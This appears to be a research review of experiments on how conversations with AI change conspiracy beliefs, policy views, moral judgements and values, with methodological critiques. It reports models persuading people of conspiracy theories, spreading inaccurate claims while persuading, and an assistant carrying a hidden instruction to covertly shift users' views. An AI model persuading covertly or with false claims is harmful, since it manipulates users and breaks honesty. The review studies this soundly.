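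| Theories discussed | Fall in belief compared with control group (points) | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own choice, 2024 | 16.8 and 12.3 | 1.15 and 0.79 |
| Participant's own choice, newer model | 13.1 | 0.88 |
| Antisemitic theories | 13.1 | 0.64 |
| Covid-19 | 7.9 | 0.63 |
| Attacks on Trump and Kirk | 7.0 and 7.5 | 0.38 and 0.37 |

Comparing effects in standard deviations (SD) exaggerates the AI's advantage over a typical deep canvass, which has an effect of 0.1 SD. Researchers admitted only believers to the AI trials. Their ratings were close together near the top of the scale, so the SD was small and a given change in points produced a larger effect in SDs. In the Kirk trial, a fall of 7.5 points was 0.37 SD when people rated their own theory. On a standard question about a cover-up, where answers varied more, the same 7.5-point fall was only 0.29 SD.

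Rabb and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the effect remained after about five weeks. This figure measures how well each person's change during the session predicted their change five weeks later, where 1 would mean that changes lasted in full. Careless or random answers lower it even if nothing has faded. The usual measure, the share of the average change that remained, was 80 per cent in the treated group, where average belief went from 82 to 67 and then back to only 70. However, belief in the control group also drifted down in those weeks, which narrowed the gap between the groups.

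### Facts do most of the work

Tom might change his mind because the AI is polite, because he thinks machines are neutral, because eight minutes of discussion wears him down, or because the AI's evidence is good. Costello and colleagues tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8 points, although it told more stories and appealed more to empathy.

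No other change clearly weakened the effect. It was about as large when the AI gave answers half as long, when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. Each of these groups had fewer than 140 people, so the effect could have fallen by a third without the researchers detecting it. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the person's stated reasons had about 79 per cent of the effect of the whole conversation.

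The AI's reputation for neutrality isn't essential either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also reduced belief when people thought the AI was human. In the Covid trial, belief fell by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist, and by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI.

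The trial on antisemitic theories is a good check on demand effects. The researchers told one group just that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. This made the desired answer obvious, but it lowered belief by only about 4 points, compared with 13 after the AI's arguments.

### The same method in reverse

If people respond to what look like facts, an AI should also be able to talk them into a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans, who each chose a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, raised belief almost as much.

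The researchers then tried four of the most advanced models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments sharply reduced the rise in belief that GPT-4o produced, to 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

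For ethical reasons, the AI then corrected its false claims in a second conversation with everyone it had misled. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the AI misled people. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from the same kind of source, while people were still taking the survey. Because everyone was corrected, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Outside an experiment, a misled person may never see a correction, or may see one only after telling friends about the theory.

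Among people who heard arguments against their theory, 16 per cent moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. The average change was similar in both groups because the arguments in favour produced many small changes.

### Views on policy

Opinions about a policy, unlike beliefs about a conspiracy theory, can differ even among people who know all the facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues.

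Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 10 percentage points, 41 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5, conversations shifted opinion 52 per cent more than a message did. A written message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. This isn't far from the 79 per cent in the conspiracy trial, even though the message here did not respond to anything the reader had said. One month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

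The experiments also compared what makes a model persuasive:

- Size: a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers: two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best. With its help, a small model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.
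- Personal information: telling the model about the user added only 0.4 points.
- Strategy: a model with instructions to supply facts and evidence achieved 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one simply told to be as persuasive as it could.

When the researchers told a model to imitate deep canvassing, it did worse than with the plain instruction. We can't infer much about human canvassers from this, because their method depends partly on a real person's story and researchers measured its effects over months.

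The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, which the researchers call information density, helps explain most of these differences. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The same methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, the share of its claims rated accurate by fact-checking fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors seem to be a by-product rather than the cause of its persuasiveness, since telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

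Most of these issues involved little party loyalty, but conversations with AI can also shift people's preferences between candidates. Lin and colleagues found this in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In their own experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. In the first three experiments, British participants exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for one of ten policies, without being told whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

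The weakest human persuaders were 132 ordinary people from an online panel. Another 87 were selected through a four-round tournament with more than a thousand entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and half had held at least 10,000 such conversations.

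| Persuader | Shift in policy views compared with control group (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI with human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters may have improved slightly, but the gain could be due to chance. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

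The AI's great advantage was how much it wrote. It replied within a second, in 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace and message length, it made only about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated this version's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell too, but only about half as much.

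This is strong evidence that the AI won by writing more, but weaker evidence that claims alone were responsible, because the slower AI also wrote less of everything else. The coached debaters made about five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as the slower AI, which made 12. Either the first few claims do most of the persuading, or each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive. As in the earlier study, claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of false claims a partner made had almost no connection with whether people suspected the partner of making things up.

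All these conversations were typed, and the ranking might be different face to face, which is how canvassers usually work. In a doorstep conversation, they can use their voice and read the other person's expression, but they can't deliver 37 facts without losing the listener's attention.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. For the policy experiments, 2,782 people responded, usually about ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (14 per cent retained) and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (5 per cent retained).

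Allowing for error, the AI's later effect was between 0.4 and 3.3 points, so some of it almost certainly lasted. The humans' later effect could be zero or as high as 1.9 points, a quarter of what it was at first. We therefore can't say that people forget human arguments faster than the AI's, but the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, so they had more freedom in the analysis than is ideal.

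In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. At that rate, almost none would remain after ten months, so any lasting change must come from a small part of the effect that fades far more slowly than the rest, as was the case with election advertisements.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour, and is perhaps the closest of the four to a test of values. After their conversation, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence. The 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, raised them by 6.6 pence.

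About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect, and the AI's lead over the canvassers had dropped from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, a difference that could be due to chance. If the conversation had made people care more about children in poor countries, the second pound gave them an easy opportunity to show it. However, an increase of a penny or two could have gone undetected, and some people may have felt they had already done their share.

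### Warmth towards the other party, and refugees

People can also warm to a group after talking with an AI playing one of its members. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had Democrats talk for five minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. These Democrats rated Republicans 9.8 points (0.46 SD) warmer than did a control group that debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. Santoro and Broockman's video calls between real political opponents had about the same immediate effect.

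A week later, 924 of the 1,104 participants answered again, and the difference in warmth was 1.0 point, or 11 per cent of the original effect, which could be chance. Averages may not be the best measure, because so many Democrats rated Republicans near zero. When the analysis instead used how participants ranked relative to one another, about 21 per cent of the effect remained.

In the meantime, though, it may have affected what people did. In another experiment, participants had to choose between a real conversation with someone from the other party and three minutes of thinking about their own death. After talking to the chatbot, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of the control group.

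Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, tested several kinds of chatbot conversation about refugees, the subject Marta discussed on the train. In the most effective one, a role play, the chatbot asked participants to imagine being a refugee leaving home or arriving at a border, and to describe what they thought and felt. This raised willingness to support refugees by 9.7 percentage points more than a neutral chat did in a first British experiment, and by 12.6 points more in Kenya. General impressions of refugees, such as whether they seem warm and trustworthy, hardly changed in either country.

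Another British experiment added a follow-up after two weeks. Role play initially raised support for refugees by 7.7 percentage points, and the estimated effect fell to 5.9 points at follow-up. The estimated effect on support for policies that help refugees rose from 7.6 to 9.6 points. But with only 521 people spread over several kinds of conversation, neither follow-up estimate was clearly different from zero after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the effects may have lasted in full or vanished.

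Correcting misconceptions about refugees had almost no effect in the first British experiment, even though facts worked well elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the facts did not address people's objections. Someone can accept that their town took in two hundred refugees, not two thousand, and still not want a hostel on their street. In Kenya, the same conversation raised support by 6.9 points.

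### What was left after each conversation

The table puts these follow-ups side by side, with the human persuaders for comparison.

| Outcome | Immediate effect | Interval | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in own conspiracy theory | −16.8 points | 2 months | about 100% |
| Belief in antisemitic theory | −13.1 points | 5 weeks | 49%, by a different calculation |
| Belief in a theory the AI argued for | +13.6 points | none | unknown, corrected at once |
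| Policy views, GPT-4o | about 10 pp | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Policy views, newer AI models | 12.9 pp | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Policy views, human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 5–10 months | 5%, could be zero |
| Donations from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pp | 4.5 months | none detected |
| Warmth towards the other party | 9.8 points | 1 week | 11% or 21% |
| Support for refugees, role play | 7.7 pp | 2 weeks | 77%, could be zero |
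| Refugee policies, role play | 7.6 pp, could be zero | 2 weeks | over 100%, could be zero |

### Why corrected beliefs may last longer

Corrected beliefs seem to last best and warmth worst, with policy views in between. The difference between beliefs and warmth is hard to dismiss, since changes in warmth faded more in a week than changes in conspiracy beliefs did in two months. The evidence for a difference between beliefs and policy views is thinner and comes mainly from the first experiment from 2024. The 49 per cent for antisemitic theories is not far above the 36 to 42 per cent for policies, and nobody has questioned former conspiracy believers after ten months.

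If the difference is real, one explanation is that the AI takes away a person's reasons for a belief. Suppose Tom's main evidence is that one bullet could not have hit both Kennedy and the governor sitting in front of him. The AI explains that the governor's seat was lower and further in, so the two men were in line. Whenever Tom thinks of the bullet again, he will probably remember that there is an answer, and he would need a new reason to recover his old confidence.

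People usually keep their old reasons after a conversation about policy. If an AI gives Tom 37 claims in favour of a higher tax on flights, he will still like cheap holidays a month later, when he has forgotten most of the claims. In Coppock's terms, the AI has added considerations on one side, and their weight then falls. Warmth towards the other party may depend even less on reasons. Democrats who have spent a pleasant five minutes with an imaginary Republican have no argument to remember, although many will have learned that Republicans care more about the environment than they thought.

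The donation results fit less well with the idea that information makes persuasion last. The AI had instructions to give people concrete facts about what their money would achieve, yet no detectable effect remained. Perhaps people remembered that the charity does good work, which they had hardly doubted, and only the sense of urgency faded.

Counter-messages could produce the same pattern. Few people hear a new argument about the Kennedy assassination in a given month, whereas taxes, immigration and the failings of the other party are in the news daily. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing old conspiracy theories with ones that are still being promoted. If the drop in belief in fraud at the 2020 election, which politicians kept alleging, lasted as long as the drop in belief in a plot against Kennedy, a lack of opposing messages could not be the main reason the drops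 lasted.

The way researchers ask may also make changes in conspiracy beliefs look more lasting. At each follow-up, Tom rates the same sentence, written from his own account, and he may remember that an AI rebutted it. Someone asked about a flight tax gets a general question, which is less likely to remind them of the conversation. This can't explain everything, because the immediate effect was just as large when the sentence left out the participant's own evidence. But nobody has tested whether the wording affects how much of the change remains after two months.

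### Effects beyond the subject discussed

Tom can give up the Kennedy theory without changing what he cares about. A broader change should also affect his views on matters the AI never mentioned.

There is some sign that changes in one belief spread to related beliefs, though the effects are small. In the first experiment from 2024, belief in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points, compared with 17 for the theory under discussion. The trials on current events also tested beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second would-be assassin. Costello and colleagues found that people who had talked with the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk trial, a similar test with a deadly attack on a church found no difference. People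 who had talked with the AI did score 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later, but that result was barely statistically significant.

So one conversation with an AI may make some people slightly less inclined to suspect conspiracies. That general outlook is a belief about how often powerful people conspire, not a value.

Attitudes can also depend on beliefs. Debunking antisemitic theories did not change the average participant's view of Jews. But among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Some of their dislike had apparently depended on a false belief and weakened when the belief did. Five weeks later, a direct comparison of the groups no longer showed a clear difference, but with so few people, a real one could easily have been missed.

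## Single AI conversations about moral judgements

Whether people judge an act wrong must depend partly on what they think matters, so lasting changes in moral judgements would be better evidence of changed values than anything in the conspiracy experiments. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that five minutes with a chatbot can produce such changes.

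### Eight conversations in Hong Kong

The experiment took place at the University of Hong Kong with 53 young adults. Each judged eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They had 13 seconds to rate how immoral an act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and 8 seconds to rate how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

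For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. If someone's first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, citing things like motives and pressure. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, citing things like foreseeable harm and the duties of a role. For the other four acts, a neutral chatbot talked about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The table shows average ratings from the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed toward leniency on some acts and strictness on others.

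| | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Both changes were still present after two weeks and, if anything, had grown. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may last longer than that of other people, because earlier research found that conformity to others' opinions wears off within about three days. But very few effects in other persuasion experiments grew after the conversation ended, so the growth here needs an explanation.

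### What a useless chatbot would achieve

The chatbot nearly always argued for moving a rating towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean moves ratings the same way. Suppose 200 people judge the manager. Half think the act deserves a 7 and half think it deserves a 3, but 10 people in each half rush the first rating and press the other number by mistake. The chatbot changes nobody's mind, and two weeks later everyone gives the rating they really hold. The people who first pressed 7 now average 6.6 and those who first pressed 3 average 3.4, so both averages have moved towards the middle.

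| | First rating | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| People who first answered above 5 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| People who first answered below 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Everyone together | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose 100 people first press 7, but 10 of them don't mean it and answer 3 the second time. The group's average falls to 6.6, and the low group's average rises for the same reason. The chatbot then seems to have persuaded both groups, even though nobody changed their mind. A control average that combines everyone stays at 5, so it doesn't show these shifts. Teng and colleagues averaged their neutral condition this way.

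Their overall measure has the same weakness. It expresses each change as a share of the first rating and counts changes in the direction the chatbot argued for as positive. The neutral chatbot argued for neither direction, so rises counted as positive and falls as negative, and they partly cancelled out. On this measure, the useless chatbot in the example would score 0.095 and its control group 0.038. The real scores after two weeks were 0.158 and 0.030, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

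Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, showed that regression to the mean can look like conformity. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, the students saw a box that supposedly held other students' average rating, but the number was invisible. Half an hour later they rated the faces again, and a standard analysis made it look as if they had conformed to the invisible numbers. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings.

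Regression can also explain why the changes in Hong Kong grew. Five minutes after rating an act, people remember their rating and tend to repeat it. Two weeks later most will have forgotten it, so they judge the act again.

Regression to the mean could explain all of the change in the leniency row. The neutral acts averaged 5.4, and the acts in that row started 2.1 points above this average and had moved a quarter of the way back to it after two weeks. Regression alone would produce that change if ratings two weeks apart correlated at .75, which would be fairly high for a judgement made in 13 seconds. The acts in the strictness row started 2.2 points below the average and moved two-thirds of the way back, which would require a correlation of only .33. The chatbot therefore probably did make some people stricter, unless low first ratings were more often mistakes than high ones.

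### Comparing like with like

To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the neutral acts in their supplement into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Straight after the conversation, neither group's ratings had clearly changed, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about had. So regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. Second thoughts might explain some of it, because people who spent five minutes discussing the manager had time to correct a hasty rating, unlike those who spent it discussing cats. Costello and colleagues point out that explaining a belief can by itself expose gaps in a person's understanding.

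Teng and colleagues compared ratings from straight after the conversation with ratings from two weeks later. Ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed roughly the same, while high ratings of neutral acts fell. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the chatbot's effect is the gap between the persuaded ratings and the neutral ones, and that gap shrank. The persuaded ratings may have stayed level only because fading persuasion raised them while regression to the mean lowered them. The low ratings showed a similar pattern, but it could be due to chance.

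The study does not compare how far ratings moved from first to last for persuaded and neutral acts that had similar first ratings. That comparison would settle whether persuasion or regression to the mean explains the change. An even better test would randomly assign the chatbot to argue for leniency or strictness, so that regression could not be mistaken for persuasion.

The punishment ratings are a slightly cleaner test, because the direction in which the chatbot pushed people depended on how immoral they thought an act was, not on how much they wanted to punish it. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on these ratings at first, but two weeks later the difference from the neutral condition was small enough to be due to chance. Teng and colleagues reply that they instructed the chatbot to change only immorality ratings, and that punishing is a separate kind of judgement. That is reasonable,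 but someone who had really come to see favouritism as a serious wrong would probably want it punished more.

### Judging a case again and holding a different value

Even a lasting change in these ratings would not show that people's values had changed. Within an hour, the same 26 people became more lenient about some acts and stricter about others. Someone who had come to care more about fairness should be stricter about both the manager and another of the eight acts, a player passing the ball only to his friends. Changes in opposite directions look more like new thoughts about particular cases.

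Suppose Marta first gives the manager an 8. The chatbot asks what pressure he was under and whether the company could still reverse the promotion, and she lowers her rating to 6. She may value fairness as much as before but picture the promotion differently.

People also change their moral judgements when nobody is persuading them. *How stable are moral judgments* (Rehren, 2022) presents the stability of such judgements as a clue to how far they depend on values. In the surveys described in Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), changes in judgement could not easily be explained by people reconsidering their reasons.

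*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice swayed people's judgement of a dilemma whether or not an argument came with it. It suggests that people find dilemmas burdensome and welcome any advice that relieves them of the burden. Someone who accepts advice for that reason has not adopted the principle behind it.

### Chatbots with principles

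Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to change people's moral views more generally, using one chatbot programmed with deontological principles and another with utilitarian ones. Deontology holds that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong because they break a moral rule, even if they would do more good than harm. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall results for everyone. If a self-driving car could save five people only by running over one, a utilitarian would usually want it to, while a deontologist would not.

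In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned 60 of them to the deontological chatbot and 64 to the utilitarian one. Each person discussed all 20 dilemmas with their chatbot, in about 50 exchanges, and judged each dilemma after discussing it. Two weeks later, they judged the same dilemmas alone again. Because the assignment didn't depend on anyone's first answers, regression to the mean can't explain a difference between the groups.

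In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does enough good for the two principles to conflict. In the other ten, it does too little good to be right on either view. Let h be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the benefit is large, and k the share when it is small. A method called process dissociation then gives two scores:

U = k − h

D = h / (1 − U)

U, the utilitarian inclination, measures how much a person's answers depend on results. D, the deontological inclination, estimates how often the person rejects harm when results do not decide the answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts when the benefit is small and five of the ten when it is large has a U of 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5) and a D of 0.83 (0.5/0.6).

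The table shows how much further each inclination leaned towards the matching chatbot's principles than it did in the other group, in standard deviations.

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Utilitarian inclination | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

After adjustment for small starting differences, 57 per cent of the change in deontological inclination remained, as did 83 per cent of the change in utilitarian inclination. These effects are large, several times the size of those from deep canvassing.

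The main reason for doubt is that participants might have remembered their earlier answers, or the chatbot's opinion, without applying its principle to anything else. They had argued about each of these 20 dilemmas and then committed themselves to an answer. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the influence of memory, and conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but 20 new dilemmas would have been a much better test.

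In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas, with or without a chatbot, and then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not been programmed to discuss, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot lowered support for the policies by making people more deontological, with the largest effect about half a point on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

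Each of these indirect effects is the chatbot's influence on people's inclinations multiplied by the strength of the link between those inclinations and views on a policy. Random assignment supports the claim that the chatbot changed people's inclinations, but not that those inclinations changed their policy views, because people who reject harm more often may oppose a policy for other reasons, such as general caution. The participants had also just spent a long session hearing why they should refuse things, and may have carried on refusing. Nobody asked them about the policies again later.

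### Twelve minutes on intellectual humility

Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 Americans to talk with a chatbot about either intellectual humility or an unrelated topic, such as firefighters. In the 12-minute conversation about humility, people explained the idea in their own words, applied it to situations and then thought of their own examples.

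Their self-ratings rose by 0.19 points more than the control group's on a seven-point scale. Among the 346 people who answered again 14 days later, the difference was the same, although given the margin of error it could have shrunk or grown by about half. Mahjabin and Baten report effects of g = 0.46 at first and 0.41 at follow-up. Hedges' g measures effects in SDs, but they seem to have used the SD of how much people changed, which was about 0.4 points. Dividing by the ordinary SD between people, 0.76 points, gives an effect of 0.25 SD.

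That is still impressive, given that a five-week philosophy course had failed to raise the same thing clearly, according to research they cite. But the chatbot taught people about the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs, which is almost exactly what the questionnaire covers. People then rated statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". After such a lesson, the better answer is obvious, and it may still be two weeks later.

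Mahjabin and Baten explain that they did not measure behaviour because it is hard to interpret. For instance, a person who listens politely may only dislike conflict. They also cite evidence that the wish to look good does not unduly distort answers to questionnaires like theirs. That evidence is less reassuring for people who have just had a lesson in humility than for people who answer without preparation.

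A self-rated trait describes what someone is like, so it isn't quite a value either. Someone may admire people who change their minds but rarely do so themselves. One of the six statements in the questionnaire, about recognising the value of other people's opinions, comes close to a value, but "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence" describes conduct. A conversation that convinced people they ought to be humbler would change their values, but the questionnaire can't distinguish that change from a belief that they already are humbler.

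### A shift that lasted minutes

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) split the 57 items of one of Schwartz's questionnaires into three equivalent parts, so that 200 Americans could report their values three times in about half an hour without seeing an item twice. Before each report, participants read a different real dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay, and wrote advice. Before giving advice on the second dilemma, three-quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text about it.

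The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. Even so, people who talked with them gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 SD, mostly because self-enhancement rose. By the third dilemma, which people handled without AI in about six minutes, the difference was close to zero. With only 50 people per group, some of the shift could have remained undetected, but most of it had probably gone.

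These chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone, so the experiment doesn't show the largest effect a conversation can have. It does show how easily people's recent thoughts affect their answers to a value questionnaire. Scores for the four groups of values on Schwartz's circle even shifted together, as they should in a real change, so that pattern is not enough to identify a lasting change of values.

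### The study nobody seems to have run

Suppose a chatbot tries to make Marta care more about the welfare of strangers by talking with her about refugees. To show that conversations like this one change values, researchers would need to do four things:

- Assign people at random to this conversation or to an equally demanding one on another subject, whatever their first answers were.
- Give everyone a standard value questionnaire some weeks beforehand, then again after a month and after a year, in surveys with no obvious connection to the conversation.
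- Ask about situations that the chatbot never mentioned, such as the treatment of prisoners or factory workers abroad.
- Observe behaviour that costs something, such as giving time or money, preferably through records that people don't associate with the study.

Several experiments have parts of this design:

| Experiment | Standard value questionnaire | New situations | Costly behaviour | Last follow-up |
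|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | no | no | no | 2 weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues, dilemmas | no | no | no | 2 weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues, policies | no | yes | no | none |
| Mahjabin and Baten | no | no | no | 2 weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | yes | yes | no | minutes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | no | no | yes | 4.5 months |

Studies have tracked changes in attitudes for longer than changes in values. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, some of the attitude change from conversations with an AI remained after 18 weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to how much they changed. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 30-minute exercise that targeted particular values and still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

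*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested whether talking with a chatbot changed the behaviour of people who had posted toxic comments online. A sizeable minority reflected on what they had done and even expressed a willingness to change. But researchers found no difference in later behaviour between people who had talked with a chatbot and a control group, and those who had reflected did no better than those who had been hostile.

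A full study would have to be large, but not impossibly so. For the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (2.8/d)² × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between people's first and last answers. If the effect after a year were 0.1 SD and r were .7, each group would need about 800 people who were still answering. Experiments on political persuasion have recruited many times that number.

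Ethics may be a greater obstacle. Rahman and colleagues told participants at the end of the session that the experiment was about changes in their values, as researchers normally do after concealing a study's purpose. In a year-long study, that explanation could undo the change or prompt people to guard against it, so researchers would have to withhold the explanation for the whole year.

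## AI persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all chatbot experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a set subject. In everyday use, people ask an assistant to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet, so an AI meant to change their minds first needs a chance to raise the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an experiment on how much this matters. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, who ran the Miami canvass with Broockman, gave thousands of people an assistant for ordinary use and hid an instruction in it.

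### An assistant with a hidden instruction

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by being more subtle. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For four weeks, these people got used to an assistant that worked much like ChatGPT. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

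- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody without conditions.
- For 1,106 people, the assistant had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The instruction allowed only one or two sentences of argument per conversation, and only when the person was already talking about something like jobs, money or taxes. Suppose Tom supports a basic income and asks how to budget after losing his job. The assistant would answer his question and then mention in passing that some people propose a basic income for such cases, but that it would be very expensive.

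The researchers chose basic income to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, and everyday talk about work and money offers many chances to raise it. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had come across the topic at least once, but the assistant had raised it in only 3.4 per cent of their conversations. The assistant also sometimes hedged, so only 44 per cent of the group read an argument for the side it was supposed to take.

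| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
| Effect on views of basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month, as yes or no | 1 pp, could be chance | 21 pp |
| Effect on the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
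| Time of measurement | end of the eight weeks | straight after |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert persuasion, partly because some people in the covert condition never saw an argument for the assigned side. Among those who did, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. Fifty-four words in the middle of budget advice are also a much weaker treatment than a conversation devoted to the subject.

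The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect only within minutes. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's effect on policy views did, about 0.14 SD would have been left after a month. If it faded as much as the effects of newer models had after five to ten months, 0.05 SD would have been left, about the same as the covert effect on those it reached. Some of the 0.36 SD may also be a demand effect, since people could easily tell which answers the chatbot was promoting.

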